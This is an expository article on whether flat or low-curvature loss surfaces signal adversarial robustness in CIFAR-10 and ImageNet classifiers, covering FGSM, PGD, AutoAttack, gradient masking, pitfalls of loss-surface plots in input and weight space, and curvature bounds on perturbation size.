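# Loss-surface smoothness and curvature as evidence of adversarial robustness

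## Loss surfaces, adversarial attacks and why flatness seemed a sign of robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a neural network gets it wrong. A network is adversarially robust to the extent that no such inputs exist. Robustness is hard to measure directly because nobody can try every small change to an image, so researchers have looked for signs of it that are easier to measure. One is the shape of the loss surface, the graph of the network's error as a function of its input or its weights. Researchers reasoned that if the surface around an image is flat or smooth, small changes to the image should do little harm. How reliable this sign is depends on how one defines flatness and measures robustness.

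### The classifier and its loss

Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes such as dog, frog and truck. This is the task of CIFAR-10, a standard test set in the field. Given a photograph x, the network computes ten scores, its logits z₁ to z₁₀, and answers with the class that has the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

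The cross-entropy loss is −log p(y), where y is the correct class. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Whenever the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the prediction is correct, because the correct class has more than half of the probability.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest single change) lets the attacker move every number by up to 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person will hardly notice these changes, but an ordinary network fails on the attacked images. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli,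 Fawzi and colleagues (2018) report a network with 94.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% on images attacked at this budget.

### Attacks, and what robust accuracy measures

To find such a change, the attacker looks for a point inside the budget where the loss is high. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

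x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel value has its own allowance, so the attacker spends all of each one, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the best possible attack. On a curved surface the gradient at x may be out of date before the step ends, and it pays to take smaller steps and look again. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this:

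xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π clips every pixel value back into the allowed range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

The same machinery serves for defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

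The attack looks for the inner maximum, and training adjusts the network to minimize it. Adversarial training solves this problem approximately by running PGD against the current network at each step and training on the results. If the inner maximum were exact and the final value close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on the data used. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this, because PGD only searches for the maximum and may miss it.

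Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, so the figure means little without the name of the attack. A single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

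*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack as a common test of robustness. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss built from differences between logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of 49 published networks without random components, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The network from Mądry's group fell only to 44.04%. A network from another group kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy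 version of PGD but had 0.00% under the logit version.

A gap of that size is possible because softmax can saturate. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, where the correct class has weight p(y) − 1 and every other class has its own probability as its weight. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand leaves the network's answer for every image unchanged, but p(y) is then so close to 1 that all these weights round to zero, and a gradient attack has no gradient to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists ways this can happen. The gradients may be tiny, as they are here, point the wrong way, or be too noisy to use.

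AutoAttack does not prove that a defence is robust either, because it runs the same four attacks on every defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks meant to be adaptive, and got past every one. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A geometric sign of robustness that was easy to compute would therefore be valuable, because it would spare researchers the skilled work of designing a new attack for each defence.

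### Slope, curvature and the two spaces

Two quantities describe the surface near a point. The gradient collects the first derivatives, and its size is the slope. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives; its eigenvalues give the curvature, that is, how fast the gradient changes along particular directions. A function of two variables is enough to see how they differ:

L(a, b) = 2a + 5b²

At the origin the gradient is (2, 0), so the slope is 2. The Hessian has 0 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the curvature is 0 along a and 10 along b. A step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by 0.2, while the same step along b raises it by only 0.05. At a distance of 1, however, the loss rises by 2 along a and by 5 along b. An attacker who computes the gradient only at the origin won't move along b, because the slope in that direction is zero there, and so will miss the larger increase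 in loss.

Flat and smooth are therefore different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. A surface is flat over some distance if the loss changes little over that distance, and smooth if the gradient changes little. The function 100a is smooth, with zero curvature everywhere, but a step of 0.1 raises it by 10. A surface that is steep and smooth like this is easy to attack. The function 0.001 · sin(1000a) is flat, since it stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its gradient swings from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.003. The distance over which smoothness is measured also matters. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and such networks are piecewise linear in their inputs. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note, the Hessian of the logits is then exactly zero at the point where one computes it,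 even if the gradient is different a few pixel steps away.

A loss surface can show how the loss changes with the input or with the weights. Adversarial attacks change the input, but much of the discussion of flatness is about weight space. In input space, the weights stay fixed while one image changes, so each image has its own surface, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions. The surface in weight space usually shows the average loss over a whole data set of fixed images as the weights change, and it can have millions of dimensions.

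### Why flatness looked like robustness

In input space, a flat enough loss surface around a correctly classified image rules out adversarial examples. Suppose the image has a loss of 0.1. For the network to misclassify it, the loss must rise to at least 0.69, so if it rises by less than 0.59 everywhere within the budget, no adversarial example exists. This argument is sound but adds little, because "the loss stays low everywhere within the budget" is almost a restatement of robustness. The hard part is checking that the loss does stay low. The set of allowed images around one CIFAR-10 photograph is a box with up to 2³⁰⁷² corners, and any measurement samples very little of it. A gradient describes the surface at one point, and a surface plot usually covers one plane. Drawing a conclusion about the whole box from either requires assuming that the rest of the surface behaves like the sampled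 part, and gradient masking can make that assumption false.

The weight-space intuition starts from a linear model, which multiplies its input by a weight vector. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, set out the informal version. Let the perturbation be a small multiple δ of the input itself. Then

w(x + δx) = wx + δwx = (w + δw)x

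and the model's output is what it would have been had the input stayed put and the weights moved. If the loss is flat in weight space, moving the weights a little does no harm, so neither does moving the input. The trick extends to any perturbation r: adding r to the input has the same effect as adding v = (w·r / ‖x‖²) x to the weights. For w = (2, −1), x = (3, 4) and r = (0.1, −0.1), the output goes from 2 to 2.3. Changing the weights to (2.036, −0.952) and leaving the input alone also gives 2.3. The size of v is at most ‖w‖‖r‖/‖x‖, so a small change to the input corresponds to a small change to the weights, provided that the weights are not too large or the input too small.

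In a nonlinear network the step is not automatic. Walter and colleagues call the linear derivation an oversimplification, and their own analysis supports a local form of robustness but not a global one. Part of the argument does survive, because the first layer of most networks still multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. From this Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived a bound on the gradient of the network's output f:

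‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f with respect to W₁‖

For a network that fits every training label exactly under squared loss, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues in weight space equals the average squared weight gradient. A flat minimum therefore limits the average squared input gradient over the training images. Input gradients and weight gradients also rose and fell together across many trained networks, both fully connected networks on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and VGG-11 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

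This link is real but narrow. The bound limits the slope only at the training images themselves, and an attacker moves away from those; Ma and Ying need further assumptions to extend it to a neighbourhood around them. The factor in front also varies between networks. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) observes that it varies enough for the right-hand side of the bound to correlate positively with sharpness in some experiments and negatively in others, so the bound cannot by itself explain the correlation that Ma and Ying saw.

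Researchers were interested in flat minima before they studied adversarial examples in deep networks. They wanted to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights in a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights in a sharp one, and so take fewer bits to describe. A network with a shorter description is simpler, and simpler networks should overfit less.

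This argument depends on how flatness is measured, which proved to be a problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* demonstrates the problem with a symmetry of ReLU networks. If the weights of one layer are multiplied by 10 and those of the next are divided by 10, the network computes the same function, but the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights grows a hundredfold. This is a problem for robustness as well as generalisation, because the two networks give the same answer to every image, including adversarial ones, and so are equally robust despite their different raw weight-space curvature. Later measures such as relative sharpness, which multiplies the curvature by the squared size of a layer's weights, are meant to remove this effect.

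Despite this, the idea spread to robustness. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) applied it to the robust loss, the loss on adversarial examples, and found that networks in flatter regions of weight space kept more of their robustness on test images.

### The "too linear" hypothesis

One early explanation of adversarial examples seems to conflict with the idea that flatness is a sign of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear, not because they are highly nonlinear, as researchers had first suspected. Suppose a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m. A perturbation that moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. With 3,072 inputs, weights of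 size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the output changes by 0.96. If each input instead moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.017, some 55 times less, which is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

Their evidence was that fast linear attacks worked. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a maxout network (a piecewise linear type) to 89.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Training on FGSM examples cut this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. They also found that the logits changed almost linearly along the attack direction. They argued that modern networks are deliberately designed to behave this way because near-linear units are easier to train.

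Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues directly contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, arguing that linearity of the loss around the data is good for robustness. Much of the conflict disappears once slope and curvature are distinguished. The dot-product argument is about slope. Many small contributions add up to a steep rise, and a linear function can be arbitrarily steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' claim is about curvature, with the slope held fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves wanted networks that are nearly constant around each training point, which a linear model cannot be while still giving different answers at different points. Such a function has little slope and little curvature near the data and bends elsewhere.

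Later work cast some doubt on the premise of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a network is roughly linear between an input and its FGSM counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly which linear pieces a network passes through along a straight line. An input and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The number of pieces does not measure how sharply the function bends where they meet, so the logits may still be nearly straight overall. But the result means that a surface can look simpler along a random direction than along the one an attacker would take.

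## How a loss surface is plotted along adversarial and random directions

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, but a loss-surface plot can show only two directions. Researchers therefore choose two directions through the image and measure the loss on the plane that contains them. Plots of the same network around the same image can look quite different on different planes, so a reader needs to know how researchers chose the directions before treating a plot as evidence.

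### The procedure in input space

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For an image x with correct class y, the steps are:

1. Choose a first direction d₁. This is usually an adversarial direction, such as the sign of the loss gradient at x.
2. Draw a random vector r and subtract the part of it that lies along d₁: d₂ ← r − (r·d₁ / ‖d₁‖²) d₁.
3. Rescale d₁ and d₂ so that one unit on each axis means a known change to the image, for example 1/255 per pixel value, or a Euclidean length of 1.
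4. For every pair (a, b) on a grid, compute x + a·d₁ + b·d₂, clip each pixel value to the valid range, and record the loss L of the result for class y.
5. Plot the recorded losses as heights or colours over (a, b). The original image sits at (0, 0).

An image with four pixel values illustrates step 2. Let d₁ = (1, 1, −1, 1) and r = (1, −1, −1, 1). Then r·d₁ = 2 and ‖d₁‖² = 4, so we subtract half of d₁ from r and get d₂ = (0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5). This vector is perpendicular to d₁, but unlike r, it changes the second pixel value three times as much as the others. Without step 3, distances along the second axis would be hard to interpret.

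The two directions are perpendicular because the plot's axes are. If two directions of length 1 had a cosine of 0.5 between them, the point (1, 1) would be 1.73 from the original image and the point (1, −1) only 1 away. The plot would show both points 1.41 from the centre, so a round valley would look narrow.

Clipping may also make the surface level off towards the edge of the plot if many pixels are near their limits, because the image stops changing. A pixel value of 250, for example, can rise by only 5 before it reaches 255, and further steps leave it unchanged. Without clipping this doesn't happen, but the network receives inputs that no image file could contain.

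### Which directions researchers choose

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, plotted the loss of an ImageNet classifier along two adversarial directions. One was the classifier's own signed gradient. The other was the signed gradient of a different network, which they chose because adversarial examples made on that network also fooled the classifier. An attack along either axis was therefore likely to succeed.

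Most later plots pair one adversarial direction with a random one. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) keeps the signed gradient for the first axis and uses a Rademacher vector, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, for the second. (Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked version.) Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues combined a random direction with the normal to the decision boundary, the direction that crosses most directly into the region where the network gives a different answer. They plotted the negative of the loss, so adversarial examples lie in the low areas of their plots.

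The first axis can also point toward an adversarial example that an attack has already found. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, with a random orthogonal direction for the second axis. Unlike a plane based on the signed gradient, this plane is certain to contain at least one adversarial example, provided the plot extends far enough. However, the plot depends on the attack, and if the attack fails, its final position may not give a useful direction.

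Papers from 2025 still plot the loss along different directions. *AdaGAT* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on adversarial training with a helper network, took the first direction from a 20-step PGD attack and the second from a Rademacher vector, and called this standard practice. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) used the gradient and a random direction. Both papers treated a flatter plot as a sign of greater robustness. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) proposed a defence that passes the image through small, randomly selected filters before classifying it. The paper plotted the defence's loss along two random directions, so neither axis was adversarial.

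The attack used to choose the adversarial axis affects which part of the loss surface a plot shows. Tramèr and colleagues compared the perturbations that one-step and many-step attacks produced on the same images. The average cosine between them was 0.13 for an ordinary ImageNet network and 0.02 for one trained on one-step adversarial examples. A cosine of 0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees, so plots along the two directions would show nearly perpendicular slices of the surface around the same image. When a network's gradients are misleading, the one-step slice may look harmless even though there are adversarial examples outside it.

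### What a random direction measures

The effect of high dimension is easiest to see in curvature. Let the Hessian at x have eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors eᵢ of length 1. Along a direction u, also of length 1, the curvature is

uᵀHu = Σᵢ λᵢ (u·eᵢ)²

The squares (u·eᵢ)² add up to 1. If u is random, no eigenvector is favoured over another, so each square averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The expected curvature along a random direction is therefore the mean of all the eigenvalues.

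Suppose that d is 3,072, one eigenvalue is 100 and the others are 0. The curvature is 100 along the top eigenvector, but its expected value along a random direction is 100/3072, or about 0.03. A step of length 0.5 changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255 if the change is spread evenly. Ignoring the slope, this step raises the loss by half the curvature times the squared length of the step, which is 12.5 along the top eigenvector and 0.004 along a typical random direction. Drawing another random direction is unlikely to reveal the high curvature, because the chance that a single draw has a curvature above 0.33, a three-hundredth of the maximum, is about 1 in 600.

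This example is extreme, but real networks resemble it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 networks and found that only a few of the 3,072 were large. They also found that the gradient points partly towards the direction of highest curvature. In their standard network, the average cosine between the two was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. In the example above, a direction with a cosine of 0.43 to the top eigenvector would have a curvature of about 18. A plot along an adversarial axis can therefore show curvature that would almost certainly not appear along a random axis.

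Slope behaves in a similar way, because random changes mostly cancel, as they did in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit. Let g be the loss gradient. If the loss is close to linear, a step of ε along sign(g) raises it by

ε‖g‖₁ = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

while a step of ε along a random vector of +1s and −1s typically changes it by ε‖g‖₂, upwards or downwards. For a gradient of Euclidean length 1 that is spread evenly over 3,072 values, ‖g‖₁ is about 55. With ε = 8/255, the signed step adds 1.74 to the loss, while the random one changes it by about 0.03. If the gradient is spread evenly over only 100 values and is zero elsewhere, ‖g‖₁ is 10 and the signed step adds 0.31. The gap between the two axes therefore depends on how many pixels the network is sensitive to.

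A loss surface plotted along one adversarial and one random direction often looks like a ramp, rising along the first and nearly level along the second. The level part is weak evidence of robustness because undefended networks have it too. In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) plotted the same input along both kinds of direction. The network's decision boundary was far from the original image along random directions, but sometimes less than one brightness step (out of 255) away along the signed gradient.

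Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, had the same difficulty when plotting the path that a network's weights follow during training. The path hardly moved when projected onto two random directions, but two directions chosen to fit it captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. Random directions fail in such cases because they are nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions that matters.

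For the same reason, orthogonalising the second direction (step 2) is almost unnecessary when that direction is random. Two random vectors in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√3072, or about 0.018. (Li and colleagues give √(2/πn) for n dimensions, which is the average size of the cosine, here 0.014.) Removing this overlap shortens the random vector by less than 0.02%. Engstrom and colleagues used their random vector as drawn, and orthogonalising it would not have visibly changed their plots. Two adversarial directions can overlap much more, in which case the step matters.

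### Choices that change the picture

The range of the axes matters most, and it can make a network look more or less robust than it is. When both directions are sign vectors and both axes run from −ε to ε, part of the plot lies outside the perturbation budget. At the corner (ε, ε), every pixel value for which the two vectors have the same sign changes by 2ε, and the other values don't change. The points (a, b) within the budget are those where |a| + |b| is at most ε, which form a diamond covering half of the square. A high peak in a corner is therefore no evidence that the network is vulnerable within the budget.

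A plot can also cover far too small a region. Guesmi and Shafique used orthonormal directions, which have a Euclidean length of 1, and ran both axes from −3/255 to 3/255. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step of length 1 changes each value by about 1/388. At the edge of the plot, a typical value has changed by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. The attacks in the same paper may change every value by four steps, about 500 times more. Almost any differentiable function looks planar over so small a region, so the smooth, nearly planar surface that Guesmi and Shafique describe gives little support to their conclusion that the defence does not mask its gradients. They also cite the small total change in loss, 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the median gradient length they report, 1.67, would typically change the loss by only about 10⁻⁴ from one side of the plot to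 the other along a random axis.

Even a well-chosen range can hide small-scale features. Tramèr and colleagues therefore plotted their surface twice, once over a wide range and once enlarged around the image, where sharp local curvature made the gradient a poor predictor of the rest of the surface. Plotting software usually stretches its colours over the values present, so a difference of 0.00005 can look as large as a difference of 5. Two networks can be compared by eye only if their plots use the same axes and colour scale.

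The height of the surface depends on the loss function. Yu and colleagues noticed that cross-entropy plots had large blank regions, where the loss was close to zero and its shape was invisible. They plotted the logit margin instead:

m(x) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and zero on the decision boundary. An attack that reduces the margin from 20 to 10 has gone halfway to the boundary, but with two classes the cross-entropy loss rises only from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, which is invisible on an axis from 0 to 5. With more than two classes, cross-entropy also has no single value at the boundary. With ten, a prediction whose loss is between log 2 (about 0.69) and log 10 (about 2.3) can be correct or wrong. To make the boundary visible, You and Lee showed each surface twice,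 coloured once by loss and once by whether the prediction was correct.

Logit rescaling that removes the gradient an attack needs also makes the cross-entropy surface almost perfectly flat around confidently classified images, but it only multiplies the margin surface by a constant. A flat cross-entropy plot may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than the image's distance from the decision boundary.

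Each image has its own surface, and most published plots show only one or a few of them. A plot of one sample gives a limited view of the data set, according to You and Lee, who also report the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images. An average of the surfaces themselves would be hard to interpret, because robust accuracy is a count of images and the average height does not determine that count. If the loss rises by 10 for one image in a hundred and stays level for the rest, the average surface rises by only 0.1 and looks safe.

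If a defence adds fresh random noise each time the network classifies an image, neighbouring points on the grid differ partly because the noise differs. Zhang and colleagues plotted one such defence in three ways. With the randomness left on, the surface was covered in spikes. Using the same random numbers for every point made it much smoother. Averaging the loss over many random draws gave a stable large-scale shape with small spikes left on it. These plots show three different functions. A simple gradient attack has to climb the raw surface, while an attacker who also averages over random draws can use the averaged one.

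Guesmi and Shafique combined the last two methods by averaging over the same 128 random draws at every point. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 11, the square root of 128, and sharing the draws removes most of the remaining noise between neighbouring points. Their grid has 41 by 41 points, so one plot takes about 215,000 evaluations, compared with 1,681 for a network without randomness. A smooth surface made this way describes the average network, and an attacker who doesn't average will see a rougher one.

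A grid can miss anything narrower than its spacing. You and Lee used 50 by 50 points between 0 and 8/255, which puts the points about 0.16/255 apart. Yu and colleagues moved in whole brightness steps. If the loss has ripples that repeat at the same interval as the grid points, every point falls at the same height on its ripple and the plot shows no ripples. You and Lee's range also starts at zero on both axes, so their plot covers only a quarter of the plane around the image. Omitting the negative half of the gradient axis is reasonable because the loss initially falls in that direction, but the negative half of the random axis is as relevant as the half they show.

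### Plots in weight space

The same procedure works when the weights move and the images stay fixed. One starts from the trained weights θ, chooses two directions δ and η with as many entries as there are weights, and plots

f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη)

where L is now the average loss over a data set. Every point on the grid requires a pass through all of the data. Weight-space plots usually have no adversarial axis, and both directions are random.

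Weights, unlike pixels, have no natural unit, so the layer rescaling from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* can change a plot without changing any of the network's outputs. For example, the network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), which has one unit per layer, computes the same function whether its weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). For an input of 1, both versions output 1. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the first version's output to 1.1 but doubles the second's to 2. A plot in raw weight units would therefore show a much sharper valley around the second version, while a plot in input space would be the same for both.

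Li and colleagues proposed filter normalisation to correct for this. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or the incoming weights of one unit in a fully connected layer. After drawing a random direction d, they rescale each filter in it to the size of the corresponding filter in the network:

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here i stands for the layer and j for the filter. A coefficient of 0.1 then changes every filter by 10%. In the small example, changing the second weight by 10% takes it from 1 to 1.1 in one version and from 0.1 to 0.11 in the other, and both outputs become 1.1.

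Li and colleagues showed the need for this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a nine-layer VGG network twice, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a sharp one, which agreed with a common belief that small batches find flat minima. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times, so the apparent sharpness did not correspond to performance on new data.

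The reversal came from the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates in each pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights further. A fixed step changes small weights by a larger proportion, which makes the valley look sharper. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard variance, so the size of the weights had no effect on its answers. When Li and colleagues redrew the surfaces with filter-normalised directions, the differences became much smaller, and the flatter minima now had lower test error.

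They took this correlation as evidence that filter normalisation captures the natural scale of the surface. Using filter-normalised plots to show that flat minima generalise well is therefore partly circular, since agreement with test error was a reason for adopting the method. The experiment shows that comparisons without normalisation are unreliable. But it measured errors on clean images, so it does not show that a flatter normalised surface means a more robust network.

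Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, found that filter normalisation can also fail. In plots of several well-known networks, including ResNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the loss grew so large away from the centre that the plots were uninformative, a problem Gabdullin calls "value explosion". Filter normalisation limits how far the weights move, but not the effect on layer outputs as the changes build up. None of the normalisation methods Gabdullin tried prevented the problem in every case. For ResNet, it disappeared when the batch-normalisation layers recalculated their statistics from each batch, as they do in training, but deployed networks do not run in that mode.

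Part of the problem may be the range of the plots. Gabdullin varied the coefficients from −20 to 20, and acknowledges that this region is rather vast and the range somewhat arbitrary. With filter normalisation, a coefficient of 1 already adds a random change as large as the filter, and at 20 little of the trained network remains. The criticism is therefore stronger against plots that cover a wide region than against plots that stay close to the trained weights.

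### What a random slice of weight space reveals

Normalisation makes two plots comparable, but each still shows only two directions. Li and colleagues note that the curvatures in a plot along two random directions are weighted averages of all the full Hessian's eigenvalues, with random weights, much as in the input-space calculation above. If the plotted surface bends downwards somewhere, the full surface must bend downwards there too. But the full surface can also bend downwards where the plot doesn't, because a plot that looks like a bowl shows only that the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones on average.

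The averaging can hide directions in which the surface bends downwards. Suppose a surface has 3,072 dimensions, with curvature 1 in 2,000 of them and −1 in the other 1,072. The mean curvature is 0.30, and the curvature along a random direction will be within about 0.05 of that value 95% of the time. Virtually every random plot would show a bowl, although the centre is a saddle point from which the surface falls away in more than a third of its dimensions.

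*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) reached the same conclusion for neural networks. It found that random projections generally misrepresent saddle points, however one averages over them, but are useful for estimating the mean curvature. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) worked through examples in which a saddle appeared as a minimum, a maximum or an almost flat region, depending on the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues. It advises against using flatness in a random projection to measure generalisation error.

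Li and colleagues had anticipated this objection and tested their plots for it. At each point of several surfaces, they computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the ratio of their sizes. Where a plot looked convex, the negative eigenvalues were small. For DenseNet, an architecture with many connections that skip layers, they were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large region. This is good evidence that these plots did not hide strong downward curvature, but it comes from the eigenvalues, so a paper that publishes only a plot does not provide it.

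Weight-space plots used to study robustness often show the robust loss, which is the loss on adversarial examples, as height. Because an adversarial example is made for a particular set of weights, researchers must choose whether to make new examples as the weights change. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, use PGD to make new examples at every point along the axis. They argue that earlier studies, including that of Yu and colleagues, were wrong to make the examples once, for the original weights, and reuse them at every point. Those examples are weaker against a network with different weights, so reusing them underestimates the robust loss away from the centre and makes the surface look too flat.

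Generating fresh attacks is slow. On one graphics card, Wu and colleagues needed about two hours to plot the surface along one random direction and about four days to plot it along two. They therefore used one direction in most cases and checked whether this was reliable. At each of several stages in the training of one network, they plotted the surface along 10 different filter-normalised random directions, and the 10 curves had nearly the same shape. Plots along two directions also showed the same stages to be flatter as plots along one. They concluded that the method describes the high-dimensional surface reliably.

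Repeating the plot along new random directions shows that the average curvature is stable and that the result is not an accident of one draw. But close agreement is expected in a space with millions of dimensions, because nearly every random direction has a curvature close to the same average. In the saddle example, 10 random plots would all show a bowl. More random plots cannot rule out a few much sharper directions, since each new random direction would miss them for the same reason as the last.

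One remedy is to choose the directions from the Hessian. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* recommends plotting along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues, so that saddle points appear as saddles in the plot. Gabdullin used the eigenvectors of the two largest eigenvalues, which also prevented value explosion for some networks. Such a plot always includes the direction of sharpest curvature at its centre. But it is still a plane through one point, and the curvature may differ a short distance away.

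## Mathematical bounds that link input curvature to robustness

Curvature matters for robustness if it brings adversarial examples closer to the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this precise with a formula for the distance to the nearest adversarial example. It uses three numbers measured at the image: how much the loss must rise before the network's answer changes, the slope of the loss, and its largest curvature. The formula is easy to compute, but it assumes that the loss is quadratic, so it guarantees nothing about a real network. Later researchers removed this assumption, but their results have some drawbacks.

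### The quadratic bound

Take a problem with two classes and an image x that the network classifies correctly. The answer changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for cross-entropy, so the attacker has to raise the loss by c = t − ℓ(x). Let g be the gradient at x, H the Hessian, ν its largest eigenvalue (taken to be positive) and u the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. The assumption is that near x

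ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Let r\* be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that raises the loss by c, and let α be its length. A perturbation of this length gains at most α‖g‖ from the slope, which happens when it points along g. It gains at most ½να² from the curvature, which happens when it points along u. Therefore

α‖g‖ + ½να² ≥ c

and solving for α gives the lower bound:

‖r\*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

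An upper bound requires only one perturbation that works. Suppose the attacker steps along u, choosing the sign so that the loss does not fall at first. The loss then rises by α|g·u| + ½να², and the same algebra gives

‖r\*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The two bounds meet when the gradient points along u, because a single step then collects both gains in full. Otherwise the gap depends on the cosine between the two directions, which averaged 0.43 in the standard CIFAR-10 network. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the formulas give these distances:

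| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound at a cosine of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

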